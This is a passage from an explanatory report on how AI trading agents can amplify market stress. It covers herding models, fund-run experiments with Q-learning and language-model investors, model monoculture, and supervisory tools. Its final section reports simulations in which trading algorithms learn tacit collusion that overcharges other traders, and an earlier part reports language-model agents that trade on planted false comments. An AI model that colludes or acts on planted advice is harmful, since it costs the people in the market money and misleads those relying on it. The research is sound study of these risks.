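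If the insurance fund runs out, the exchange can use automatic deleveraging, which closes the profitable positions of traders who bet on a fall, at a price set so that they cover the shortfall. According to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), the October crash led to the largest use of this method so far, and several exchanges used it at the same time. One of them, Hyperliquid, closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies several waves of these closures between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, the largest worth $387 million.

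Automatic deleveraging limits the exchange's loss by passing it on to other traders, but it can also spread the crash by causing more selling on other exchanges. Suppose a market maker holds $10 million of bitcoin on one exchange and has sold $10 million of futures on another, so that a gain on one cancels a loss on the other. If the second exchange closes the futures, the firm still holds the bitcoin in a falling market and has a good reason to sell it.

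In the cascade analysed in *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), the total value of open futures positions fell by 24.6%. The study also tested bitcoin's price for signs of instability before the crash. The correlation between successive price deviations, a standard warning measure, rose significantly in only four of 39 versions of the test. Prices would therefore have provided little basis for a trading halt before the fall began.

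Comparing this crash with the 2010 crash can't isolate the effect of halts. The tariffs gave some prices a real reason to fall, and forced sales of leveraged positions played a much larger part. A halt would have given traders time to add collateral but wouldn't have restored what they had already lost. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* classifies the crash as externally triggered but gives the opposite label to an April 2025 cascade that also followed tariff news, so these labels are weak evidence of the cause.

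It is unclear how much AI agents contributed. Trading records can show which accounts an exchange liquidated, but not whether a person, a fixed program or a learned policy opened their positions. The exchanges' own software carried out the liquidations by fixed rules, so they didn't require any AI. An agent trading with borrowed money would have lost control of its position at the same point as a human trader, whatever loss limit its principal had set.

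### What a halt can bound

A halt limits how fast and how far prices can move on a market while it is closed. This gives people time to find errors, disconnect faulty agents and bring in new buyers. A share's price can move further than the width of its price band, because the band follows the price. A share that drops 5% and pauses four times in a row, reopening each time at the lower price, loses about 19% of its value in a little over twenty minutes. This is still much better than Accenture's fall to one cent in three minutes, because buyers have four chances to respond.

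A halt doesn't reduce anyone's existing positions. An investor who owned the S&P 500 throughout 16 March 2020 lost 12% despite the 15-minute halt, and one who needed cash during the halt couldn't get it by selling. Agents that borrow are worse off because their lenders can demand more collateral while the market is closed. Those that can't provide it all have to sell as soon as trading resumes.

A halt also stops trading only on the venues it covers. In the United States, the market-wide breaker covers every stock exchange, and CME stops its share-index futures at the same time, so traders can't simply move to another venue. If only one exchange halts bitcoin trading, the main effect is to send its customers' orders to other exchanges, and software agents can move them in milliseconds. The remaining exchanges then have to absorb the same sales with fewer buyers.

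## Learning traders on an automated market maker: which statistics reveal the danger

A trading halt takes effect only after prices have fallen a long way. Regulators would like to know earlier whether the traders in a market tend to prolong a fall or cut it short, but they may not be able to tell from the figures they usually watch. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) compares two theoretical markets with the same volatility, value-at-risk and trading volume. Runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in one market and 1.19 in the other. The order of gains and losses distinguishes the two markets, although detecting a weak effect takes a lot of data.

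### A pool that sets its price by formula

Aldridge's agents trade with an automated market maker, the type of pool that many decentralised exchanges use. These exchanges run as software on a blockchain. In July, trading on decentralised exchanges equalled about 24% of trading on centralised ones, up from about 20% in April, according to figures in CryptoPotato's *Crypto Market Liquidity Dries Up as Daily Volumes Hit 2026 Lows* (2026).

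The best-known formula is the constant product. If a pool holds x units of one asset and y units of another, every trade has to leave

x × y = k

unchanged, and the price is the ratio of the two reserves. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a pool with 1,000 TAO and 40,000 ALPHA, two cryptocurrency tokens. Here k is 40 million and one ALPHA costs 0.025 TAO. If a trader deposits 100 TAO, the first reserve rises to 1,100, so the second has to fall to 40,000,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 36,364. The trader receives the other 3,636 ALPHA at an average price of 0.0275 TAO, and the next buyer faces a price of about 0.030 TAO. A deposit of 10% of the reserve has moved the price by 21%. In a pool with ten times as much of each token, the same deposit would move it by about 2%.

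For small trades, the percentage change in price is about twice the deposit as a percentage of the reserve. Apart from fees, one trader depositing 100 TAO moves the price as much as ten traders depositing 10 each, because the price depends only on what the pool holds. Splitting a large order therefore saves nothing here unless others trade in the opposite direction in between. This property also lets Aldridge combine all the orders in a period into one net flow.

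Real pools are more complicated than Aldridge's model, which keeps the reserves and the price impact constant. Uniswap, a widely used decentralised exchange, describes a 0.30% fee on each trade, which goes into the reserves. In newer versions, depositors can each choose a price range, so an order's price impact can change as the price moves.

### Two markets with the same volatility

In the model, the pool's return in each period is

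return = β × (direction of the last return) + news.

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. The news is random, with a typical size of s. It doesn't depend on earlier news and is as likely to be good as bad. β measures how the traders respond to price moves. Herding means trading in the direction of the last price move, and β is positive if herding outweighs trading against the move. For example, β is 1% if herding agents buy 0.5% of the reserve after every rise and sell as much after every fall, and −1% if contrarian agents do the opposite.

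Suppose that s is also 1% and the news follows a bell curve. The herding agents add 1% to the return after a rise and subtract 1% after a fall, and the contrarians do the opposite. Rises and falls are equally common, so in both markets the agents push the price up by 1% in half of all periods and down by 1% in the other half. Since the news is also the same, one-period returns have the same distribution in both markets, with a variance of β² + s². Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and the frequency of large losses depend only on that distribution, so they are the same in both markets too.

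The two markets differ in the sequence of their price changes. After a fall in the herding market, the price falls again unless the news is better than +1%, so the chance of another fall is 84.1%. A run of falls therefore has a 15.9% chance of ending in each period and lasts 1 ÷ 0.159, or 6.3, periods on average. In the contrarian market, the chance of ending is 84.1%, and the average run lasts 1 ÷ 0.841, or 1.19, periods.

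| | Herding market | Contrarian market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| One-period value-at-risk at 95% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Periods with a fall of more than 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Agents' trading per period, as a share of the reserve | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average length of a run of falls | 6.3 periods | 1.19 periods |
| Average total fall in a run | about 7% | about 1.4% |

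The contrast between 6.3 and 1.19 depends on a broad definition of stress. Aldridge defines a stress episode as an unbroken run of periods with returns below a set threshold. These figures use a threshold of zero, so every fall counts, however small, and half of all periods are stressful. If only falls of more than 2% count, episodes average 1.19 periods in the herding market and 1.00 in the contrarian one. Herding in this model mostly produces long declines made up of ordinary falls, which can still ruin a principal who holds on through them.

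The claim that value-at-risk can't distinguish the markets also applies only to a single period. Over two periods, the standard deviation is 2.5% in the herding market and 1.3% in the contrarian one. A firm that measures its risk directly from two-period returns would see the difference. But many firms measure risk over one period and multiply by the square root of the number of periods, which gives 2.0% in both markets.

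### Why a herding agent's own record looks good

An agent can make price falls longer for everyone else while keeping its own losses brief. Aldridge's herding agent holds nothing, half its maximum position or all of it, and moves one step at a time. Suppose it has $10,000 fully invested and the price falls by 3% in each period. The first fall costs it $300, and it sells half. The second costs about $145, and it sells the rest, so later falls cost it nothing. Its stress episodes therefore can't last more than two periods, whatever the price does, as long as trading costs alone don't count as stress.

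Each of those sales lowers the price for people who still hold the asset. A run of falls lasts 3.2 periods on average when β is half of s, and 6.3 when β equals s. A supervisor who inspected the agents one by one would see programs that cut their risk promptly. Forced sales after a 3% loss caused a similar problem in Wang and Saxena's simulated share market.

Aldridge's agents herd because their reward includes a large bonus for following the trend, so the model doesn't show that AI agents would herd without one. Some evidence suggests that language models are less likely to herd than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) took a laboratory experiment first run on 32 finance professionals and repeated it with four language models. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value and saw how others had traded. The models followed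 their own hint in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. When the researchers told the models how to maximise profit, they did follow the crowd where this was profitable, though not readily.

The experiment provides little evidence about β, though. Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring private information to follow others, and they distinguish it from trading on past price changes, which Aldridge models. The four models were also several generations old by late 2026.

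### Counting repeated directions

The simplest way to find the sign of β is to count how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. A share above half counts as evidence that herding dominates. When |β| is a tenth of s, the expected share is 54% in a herding market and 46% in a contrarian one, so a short record can easily give the wrong sign.

Aldridge proves that the test is wrong no more than 5% of the time if the number of periods is at least

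9 × (s ÷ β)² × ln(1 ÷ 0.05) = 9 × 100 × 3.0 ≈ 2,700,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A second proof shows that no test of any kind can be that reliable with fewer than

½ × (s ÷ β)² × ln(1 ÷ (4 × 0.05)) = ½ × 100 × 1.6 ≈ 80.

Aldridge calls this result "tight" in the sense that both numbers grow with the square of s ÷ β. Detecting feedback half as strong therefore takes four times as much data with any method. But one number is more than thirty times the other. A standard normal approximation gives a more useful estimate, which is that a test that counts directions needs about 420 periods. The best possible test, which also uses the size of each return, needs about 270.

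Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that β is either +0.1s or −0.1s. If the traders' reactions cancel out and β is zero, the test still returns one of these two results, and it reports herding about half the time. Distinguishing weak herding from no feedback, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 1,700 periods. The traders also have to behave the same way throughout, which learning agents may not do.

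How long this takes depends on the length of a period. In a market that never closes, 420 periods take about 18 days and 2,700 take 16 weeks if prices are hourly, or seven hours and 45 hours if there is a price every minute. Knight Capital's router built up its positions in 45 minutes, and the main fall in the 2010 crash took less than five.

Strong feedback can be detected sooner. When β equals s, five comparisons of successive directions are enough for 95% reliability, but the average run of falls in such a market lasts only 6.3 periods. A supervisor who starts counting when prices begin to fall will often get the answer as the run ends. The test is therefore better suited to setting limits in advance. An exchange that found directions repeating over several weeks could lower position limits or ask for more collateral before the next shock. Aldridge calls the sign of the feedback "cheap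 to read", and it does take little computation, but it often requires a long wait for enough data.

### Why profit-seeking traders join the herd

So far, the number of herding agents has been fixed. Aldridge next adds traders who care only about profit. In each period, they can trade with the trend by buying after a rise or selling after a fall, trade against it, or stay out. They reverse every trade one period later and pay a fee for the round trip.

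The exchange executes each period's orders in random order, so a rider who buys after a rise pays, on average, the price halfway through the herd's buying. The second half of that buying raises the value of the rider's position. The rider then sells halfway through the herd's orders in the next period. If the herd buys again, the rider also gains from the first half of those purchases. If the herd sells, the two effects cancel out. The average profit is therefore

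herd's price impact × chance that the direction repeats − fee.

The riders' own purchases don't appear in the formula, because buying pushes the price up and selling later pushes it back down. Trading against the herd is never profitable, because the trader loses what a rider gains and also pays the fee.

Riding becomes more profitable as more traders do it, since their purchases make another rise more likely. In Aldridge's example, the herd's impact is 0.3, measured in units of s, and the fee is 0.2. With a lone rider, the direction repeats 62% of the time and riding earns 0.185, less than the fee. If all potential riders take part, it repeats 72% of the time and riding earns 0.216, more than the fee. Riding breaks even at 21% participation. In simulations with learning traders, participation that started at 15% fell to 0.9%, and participation that started at 40% rose to 98%. With nearly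 everyone riding, falls lasted 3.6 periods on average, compared with 2.6 with the herd alone.

This makes tests of a single agent unreliable. An agent that learned in a pool without other riders would find that riding loses money and stay out, but the same agent might ride if its developer released thousands of copies.

The basic idea is much older than trading agents. In 1990, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues argued in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* that rational speculators can profit by buying before investors who buy when prices rise. Arnold and Brunner added more trading dates to that model in *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders* and mostly found the reverse. In their model, if trend-followers stop reacting to a piece of news before the asset pays out, speculators who hear the news first move the price straight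 to the level the news justifies and keep it there.

The two models differ mainly in what the speculators know. In Arnold and Brunner's model, speculators learn something about what the asset will pay on a fixed date. Aldridge's riders have no view of the asset's value and hold it for one period. Many cryptocurrency tokens never pay anything, so Aldridge's assumption is more reasonable for them than for shares or bonds.

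Aldridge's result that leaning never pays assumes that the pool has no outside price to anchor it, but most such tokens do have a price on other exchanges. Arbitrageurs can profit by closing any gap larger than the pool's fee, and *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) derives limits on how far a pool's price can be from the price in an outside market. Aldridge acknowledges that arbitrage could supply the missing negative feedback. Arbitrage does this only if the outside price is stable. If agents herd on every exchange at the same time, arbitrage keeps the prices equal while they all fall.

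### When market makers leave and when they return

Traders will take the other side of the herd if someone pays them to. Aldridge adds market makers who trade alongside the pool, absorb some of the herd's orders and earn a spread for doing so. They hold each position for one period, so their average profit is

spread − herd's price impact × chance that the direction repeats.

In the example, the spread is 0.2 and the herd's impact is 0.3, so market makers break even when the direction repeats two-thirds of the time. Without riders, the direction repeats only half the time, and the market makers shorten the average run of falls from 2.6 periods to 2.0. They dampen only the start of a trend, because from the second period on, unloading the previous period's shares cancels out the effect of absorbing new orders.

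Riders make repeats more common. Their effect depends on their capital minus the orders that market makers absorb, and market makers break even when this difference is 0.21. Market makers can absorb up to 0.30, so they stay until rider capital reaches 0.21 + 0.30 = 0.51. After they leave, nothing offsets the riders, so returning isn't profitable until rider capital falls below 0.21. When rider capital is between 0.21 and 0.51, whether market makers are present depends on the market's history.

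Market makers leave all at once because each departure makes trends more persistent and raises the losses of those who remain. When Aldridge simulated market makers and riders that learn gradually, the market makers left at about 0.6 and returned at about 0.1, so the gap between the leaving and returning levels was even wider.

In this example, the market makers' departure does less harm than the riders do beforehand. The average run of falls grows from 2.00 periods to 3.00 as riders arrive, then to 3.37 when the market makers leave. The model probably understates the second increase because it keeps the pool's reserves fixed. Depositors in a real pool can withdraw their money when prices fall, and every order then moves the price further.

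Cryptocurrency market makers left quickly in the crash of October 2025 and came back unevenly. The effective number of traders supplying liquidity fell from 8.7 to 2.8 in three hours and was back at 6.9 by midnight UTC, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). CfC St. Moritz's *Did the October 10 Crash Permanently Reshape Crypto Liquidity?* reports that the value of bitcoin orders within 1% of the market price fell from about $8 million to $3 million, then settled near $6 million. A year later, bitcoin's order books were about 75% deeper than on the day of the crash, but those of smaller coins were still thinner than in early 2025, according to CFi.CN's *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026). None of these sources measured how much money was following trends, so they can't confirm Aldridge's explanation for the delay.

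### Fees, rebates and caps on volume

An exchange could discourage riders by charging everyone the same fee. In Aldridge's example, a fee above about 0.217 makes riding unprofitable no matter how many traders do it. But no fee can make leaning profitable, and the herd keeps trading because its reward doesn't depend on making money.

Aldridge therefore prefers charging traders who take liquidity and paying a rebate to market makers, who supply it. The rebate has the same effect as a wider spread. Under Aldridge's formulas, raising the market makers' income from 0.20 to 0.21 raises the point at which they leave from 0.51 to about 0.77, and the point at which they return from 0.21 to about 0.47. At 0.22, they never leave, because riders can't make the direction repeat more than about 72% of the time.

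An increase of 10% turns a fragile market into a safe one, so a small error in estimating the herd's impact could make the rebate too low. If the rebate is larger than the charge, a trader with two accounts can trade with itself and keep the difference. In a simple pool like the one Uniswap describes, fees go to all depositors in proportion to their share, so the exchange would need a separate way to reward those who absorb a herd's selling.

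A cap on trading volume is cruder because it restricts herding and contrarian agents alike. Halving the agents' trading shortens the average run of falls from 6.3 periods to 3.2 in the herding market, but lengthens it from 1.19 to 1.45 in the contrarian market. A regulator that knew only the volatility and the volume couldn't tell which result to expect.

None of these measures caps total losses. Fees and rebates can make long falls less common, but a token holder can still lose the token's entire value, and Aldridge's model doesn't calculate how much anyone loses.

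### A pilot on three cryptocurrencies

Aldridge's simulations reproduce the formulas almost exactly, but this tests only the algebra. For evidence from real prices, the paper relies on an earlier pilot that Aldridge also led. That pilot, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026), trained reinforcement-learning agents on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI from March 2024 to February 2026. It used three different rewards, for steady returns, frequent trading and following trends. The agents traded separately against past prices and could not move them, so the pilot can't show whether herding agents prolong a fall.

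The trend-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress. This is weak support for the two-period limit, although Aldridge treats it as an example, because an agent that sells half of its maximum position after every fall will have brief losses in any market. In addition, the limit applies to agents that react only to the last period, whereas the pilot's trend-followers relied mainly on price changes over the previous 24 hours and four hours.

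Prices provide a better test. The two-hour variance ratio is the variance of two-hour returns divided by twice the variance of one-hour returns. It is one if successive returns are uncorrelated, higher if herding dominates and lower if contrarian trading does. In the model, it is 1.58 when β equals s and 0.42 when β equals −s. The pilot found 1.017 for AAVE, 1.017 for ETC and 1.010 for SUI. The corresponding test statistics were 1.28, 0.78 and 0.78, all well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. These markets therefore show no clear feedback from one hour to the next.

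The same data violate the assumption that news is independent. Large price moves came in clusters, and runs of hours with falls of more than 2% lasted 1.09–1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02–1.04 if such hours had been independent. Stress can therefore persist without any measurable herding, because turbulent hours tend to follow one another. Clustering also makes feedback harder to detect. With constant volatility, a ratio of 1.017 over 17,240 hours would give a test statistic of about 2.2 and count as significant. The pilot's statistics are lower because they allow for changing volatility. Aldridge's estimates of how much data is needed do not allow for it.

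The result doesn't refute the theory either, because herding may last only minutes, occur only in certain weeks, or be offset by arbitrage. The pilot assumes that automated market makers match the trades, but it uses general dollar quotes from Yahoo Finance rather than prices from a particular pool.

The pilot also contains two inconsistencies. Its methods section describes averaging results over five training runs for each configuration, but its results section describes one run and a visual inspection of the charts. Its summary table lists 0.22–0.27 as the autocorrelation of returns, while the text gives that range for absolute returns, which ignore direction. The text must be correct, because the autocorrelation of returns is approximately the variance ratio minus one, and the ratio of 1.017 implies about 0.017. A reader who relied on the table would wrongly conclude that herding is strong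 in these markets.

The two papers also make different predictions about real markets. Aldridge and colleagues expect more trend-following by retail investors to make crashes more frequent but not longer. The later theory predicts longer episodes of stress that are no more frequent, if total trading stays the same. The pilot proposes tests on US share prices but reports no results from them. A regulator could see more frequent crashes in the loss statistics it already collects, but to detect longer ones it would also have to track the order of returns.

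## The mutual-fund redemption experiment: agents built alike

Agents can sell together if they learn in the same way from the same losses, even without the bonus for following trends that Aldridge's herding agents received. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had thirty AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Investors that learned by trial and error all left, even when each would have earned more by staying. Investors run by a language model avoided this mistake but behaved unpredictably when the fund's prospects were middling.

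### Why one redemption hurts those who stay

The fund has fifty investors with a $1 share each. Twenty of them always stay. The other thirty choose at the same time between redeeming, which pays $1 now, and staying until the fund's investments mature. The fund can't sell its assets quickly at full value, so it has to sell $1.25 worth to raise $1. The missing 25 cents comes out of what is left for those who stay. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

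(50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ, which the paper calls the fundamental, measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment used 25 values between 0.4 and 1.

| θ | Payoff from staying if nobody else redeems | Payoff from staying if the other 29 redeem | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | $0.90 | $0.59 | Redeem |
| 0.60 | $1.20 | $0.79 | Depends on the others |
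| 0.80 | $1.60 | $1.05 | Stay |

Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, an investor should stay only if it expects enough of the others to stay. At 0.6, for example, staying pays more as long as fewer than 20 of the other 29 redeem. Bank runs work the same way, because leaving makes sense if others leave, even though everyone would get more if nobody left.

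A second version of the game adds default risk by making θ the probability that the investments succeed. Success pays the full return, as if θ were 1 in the formula, and failure pays nothing. The average payoff is the same in both versions, so an investor who cares only about the average should make the same choices.

### The hot stove effect

The trial-and-error investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps an estimate of what each action pays at each level of θ, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. It then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received:

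new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff.

Early in training, the agent often picks an action at random to explore, but does so less and less over time. Anand and colleagues trained thirty such agents together for 500,000 episodes, and repeated the training 25 times.

Without default risk, the agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. With default risk, they kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well past the point where staying is better whatever the others do.

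For example, suppose θ is 0.8, everyone is staying, and an agent has correctly learned that staying pays $1.60 on average.

1. The fund defaults and pays nothing, which lowers the agent's estimate for staying to $1.44.
2. After five defaults in a row, the estimate is $0.94. Any five episodes have only about a one in 3,000 chance of this, but it becomes likely over a long training run.
3. Redeeming reliably pays $1, so the agent starts to redeem.
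4. Redeeming provides no information about what staying would have paid. The estimate therefore remains at $0.94 until the agent happens to try staying at random, and by the end of training it picks at random in fewer than 1% of episodes.

Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

Other agents make the mistake harder to correct. A default hits everyone who stayed, so many estimates fall at once. If the others are still staying, one successful trial pays the agent $2 and raises its estimate to $1.05, which is enough for it to go back to staying. If the other 29 have switched to redeeming, the same trial pays only $1.31 and raises the estimate to just $0.98.

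At θ = 0.8, agents at every learning speed first learned to stay. The fastest learners later drifted to full redemption, while the slowest were still staying when training ended. A developer who stopped testing early would have approved agents that later caused a run.

The size of the loss also matters. When a default paid back 75 cents instead of nothing, with the same average return, the point at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2, and they no longer redeemed when staying was clearly better.

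Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the effect requires agents that almost stop exploring. They consider constant exploration unrealistic because it costs money. But a small trader can often learn from later prices what an action it didn't take would have paid. The result therefore applies better to agents that learn only from their own trades than to agents trained on recorded prices.

### Identical language models that disagree

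The researchers used DeepSeek's R1-0528 for the language-model investors. They sent the same prompt in thirty separate requests for each value of θ, and ran the experiment three times. The investors all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model compared average payoffs.

At intermediate values, some investors redeemed and others stayed, even though all were copies of the same model with the same prompt. Their written reasoning suggests that they disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to stay because that was best for all, and some expected everyone to redeem. Others assumed even odds or considered only the worst case. Arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the model correctly worked out, for example, that 20 redemptions were the break-even point at θ = 0.6. The researchers had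 turned off deliberate randomness in the model's answers, and they attribute the disagreement to tiny numerical differences between requests.

The investors agreed more about how to decide when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. They all reasoned that everyone would redeem below some cutoff, which in theory is about 0.57. With θ at 0.55 and readings up to 0.05 too high or too low, 14 investors stayed and 16 redeemed, because their readings differed. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' summary for the European Central Bank, overstates this result by claiming that such signals lead language models to "take the same action".

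The experiment never mixed the two kinds of investor or two different language models, so it compares two designs but can't show whether a mixed population would be safer than a uniform one.

### When agents see others leave

Each of DeepSeek's investors decided once and saw nobody else's choice. Language models did much worse in a game where they could see withdrawals. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all run by the same model, over twelve rounds. Depositors who stayed to the end earned about 11% if the bank survived. They tested seven models five times each, and 27 of the 35 banks failed. Four models lost every bank, while DeepSeek's lost none. But the same DeepSeek model failed all five runs of a similar game, in which lenders decide whether to renew a company's loans, so passing one test is weak evidence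 that a model will pass another.

The high failure rate is partly due to the experiment's design. The prompt included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". The simulator also decided each withdrawal at random, using the probability that the depositor reported. A depositor who reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds. With equal deposits, the bank becomes insolvent after nine withdrawals, so about a fifth of banks would fail even if every depositor reported 5% throughout.

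Letting depositors form a coalition whose members commit to keep their money in the bank reduced the failure rate from 77% to 26%. Part of the reduction was automatic, because the simulator blocked withdrawals by committed members. But depositors outside the coalition also became less likely to withdraw, with a probability near 20% instead of up to 53%. When depositors were paid to commit, 46% of banks still failed, partly because the promised payments added to the banks' debts.

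### Herding in markets with shared models

Selling in a market differs from leaving a fund because the price changes and someone has to buy. Language models often do well in markets. In Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, they relied more on private information than finance professionals did. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that they traded closer to an asset's true value than people do, with smaller bubbles, but that their final portfolios were more alike than people's.

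Agents that behave alike can help or harm a market, depending on the information they share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which copies of one model trade alongside traders who buy and sell at random. With an accurate signal of the asset's value, the price followed that value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. Every agent then received eight comments per round claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large when models did all the trading as when random traders did. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test measures how readily models follow bad advice more than whether they copy one another.

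In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value could explain. What remained was correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. This is weak evidence that the company doesn't matter, because at most four of the 21 pairs could have come from the same one.

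*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) found large differences between model suppliers. After one company announcement, all-Mistral markets produced only buy orders and all-Qwen markets produced only sell orders. In markets with five agents each from Mistral, Qwen and Llama, orders all went one way in only four of 30 cases.

Mixing models didn't guarantee a balanced market. When an announcement of layoffs included an explanation, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the group went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders. Mistral ran a third of the agents in both cases, but far more of them traded when the explanation was included. The three models are small and old, so newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. But in a later preregistered test with six other announcements, wording again changed which models traded.

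Users' instructions can make copies of one model behave differently. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that all ran on the same Qwen model and traded cryptocurrency tokens with users' real money. They traded in 2.8% to 16.8% of their decisions, depending on an activity setting the user chose. Their strategies and holdings also varied, yet the largest cascade consisted of 438 sales of one token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. The agents could choose among only twelve tokens and saw the same price and volume data, so their trades were more likely to coincide than trades in a large stock market.

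### Measuring how similar agents are

A supervisor could express the similarity of a group of agents as the number of independent agents that would carry the same risk. With N agents and an average correlation of ρ, this is

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which follows from the formula for the variance of their total. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand count as two. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses the measure for ten language-model traders in a simulated prediction market. The correlation between the models in Ross and colleagues' scenarios was about 0.48, so no number of them would count as more than about 2.1.

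This figure is easy to calculate but can be misread. Correlation may be low on ordinary days because the agents are reacting to different news, and can then jump when they all read the same false report. A low effective number isn't always bad, since agents that correctly recognise a low price should all buy. The measure is more useful if a supervisor calculates it separately for days with large price falls and combines it with the size of the agents' orders.

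It should also use orders instead of a list of installed models. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's first experiments, the models' shares of the agents differed from their shares of the orders by a total of 18 to 45 percentage points. A supervisor also needs to know when agents decided not to trade, because a market can lose its buyers without any agent placing a sell order.

### Joint stress tests

Ross and colleagues propose auditing how whole populations of models behave, in addition to testing each model. A supervisor could do this for the agents that firms actually use by running a joint stress test. It would give several firms' agents the same scenario, add up their orders, change the price accordingly and let the agents respond again. If ten firms each test alone, each can assume that someone will buy the $20 million of shares its agent sells. In a joint test, the agents sell a combined $200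 million, and the next round starts from a lower price.

The experiments suggest that such a test should run for several rounds, because many of the simulated bank runs grew from one round to the next. It should also repeat the same news in different words and include some false news. If the agents keep learning, the test needs to continue long after they seem to have settled on a good strategy. Firms could avoid handing over their software by running the scenarios themselves and sending back only the orders, but a supervisor would then need some way to check that they had used the real agents.

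### Limits on dependence on one model

A supervisor could cap the share of trading that depends on any one model. The one-sided markets in Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiment support such a cap, which would also limit the damage from a faulty update or an outage at one supplier.

The case for a strict cap is still weak. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, and mixing them doesn't correct false information that they all receive. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that putting an analyst's rating in the prompt made nearly all the models it tested follow analysts more closely. If most agents receive the same ratings, replacing half of the models may change little. A cap could also push some firms towards worse models. It makes more sense to measure similarity first and restrict a model only if its users' orders are both large and alike.

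### What supervisors would need to know

Anand and colleagues want firms to report which types of AI they use and how they trained them. The training details matter because, in their experiment, changing only the learning speed determined whether agents stayed in a sound fund or all left it. For language models, a supervisor would need to know each agent's model and version, its instructions and the news it received. The supervisor could then link these records to orders, positions and borrowing to see whether agents that sold together shared a model, a news source or a loss limit. Firms are likely to resist sharing their instructions, which may contain their strategies, but they could keep the records and provide them only after an incident.

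Simulated investors are better at revealing ways to fail than at predicting how often deployed agents will fail. In the fund experiment, removing references to investing from the prompt was enough to reduce redemptions, so a percentage measured with one prompt can't be applied to a real fund. None of the simulations was checked against the same agents' trades with real money. A company that runs many agents on one model could do this fairly easily by replaying a day such as the one with the 438 sales, giving copies of the agents the same data and settings, and comparing the simulated orders with the real ones.

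## Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Some harm from trading algorithms builds up without a crash, because every trade happens at a slightly worse price. Suppose market makers' algorithms learn to charge an extra cent per share in stocks that trade 100 million shares a day. No firm exceeds a limit, and every order is lawful. A customer who buys 100 shares loses a dollar and probably never notices, but traders as a whole lose $1 million a day, or about $250 million a year. In less than two years, they lose more than Knight Capital did.

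In 1994, the economists Christie and Schultz found that human dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Simulations now suggest that learning algorithms can arrive at wide gaps like these without any agreement.

### The reward for trading less

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market for a security that expires at the end of each period, such as an option on its last day. A few speculators know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. What the paper calls information-insensitive investors buy more when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. A market maker sees only the total orders and sets the price.

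A simplified example shows why the speculators would like to hold back. Suppose the security usually pays $10, two speculators know that it will pay $10.12 this time, and every 1,000 units they buy raises the price by one cent.

| | Units bought by each | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4,000 | $10.08 | $160 |
| Partial collusion | 3,500 | $10.07 | $175 |
| Perfect cartel | 3,000 | $10.06 | $180 |

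A cartel is hard to maintain because each member can gain by cheating. If one speculator cheats by buying 4,500 units while the other buys 3,000, the cheater earns $202.50 and the other earns $135.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit).

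In the table's middle row, Δ is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. That was also the average in the paper's main simulations with two speculators and little noise trading. The speculators' profits in those simulations were only about 10% above the competitive level, because two competing speculators already earn most of what a cartel would.

Collusion also makes prices less informative. In the example, the price reflects 67% of the 12-cent news under competition but only 58% under partial collusion. In simulations with more collusion, prices were less accurate and the market was less liquid.

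### Punishment triggered by prices

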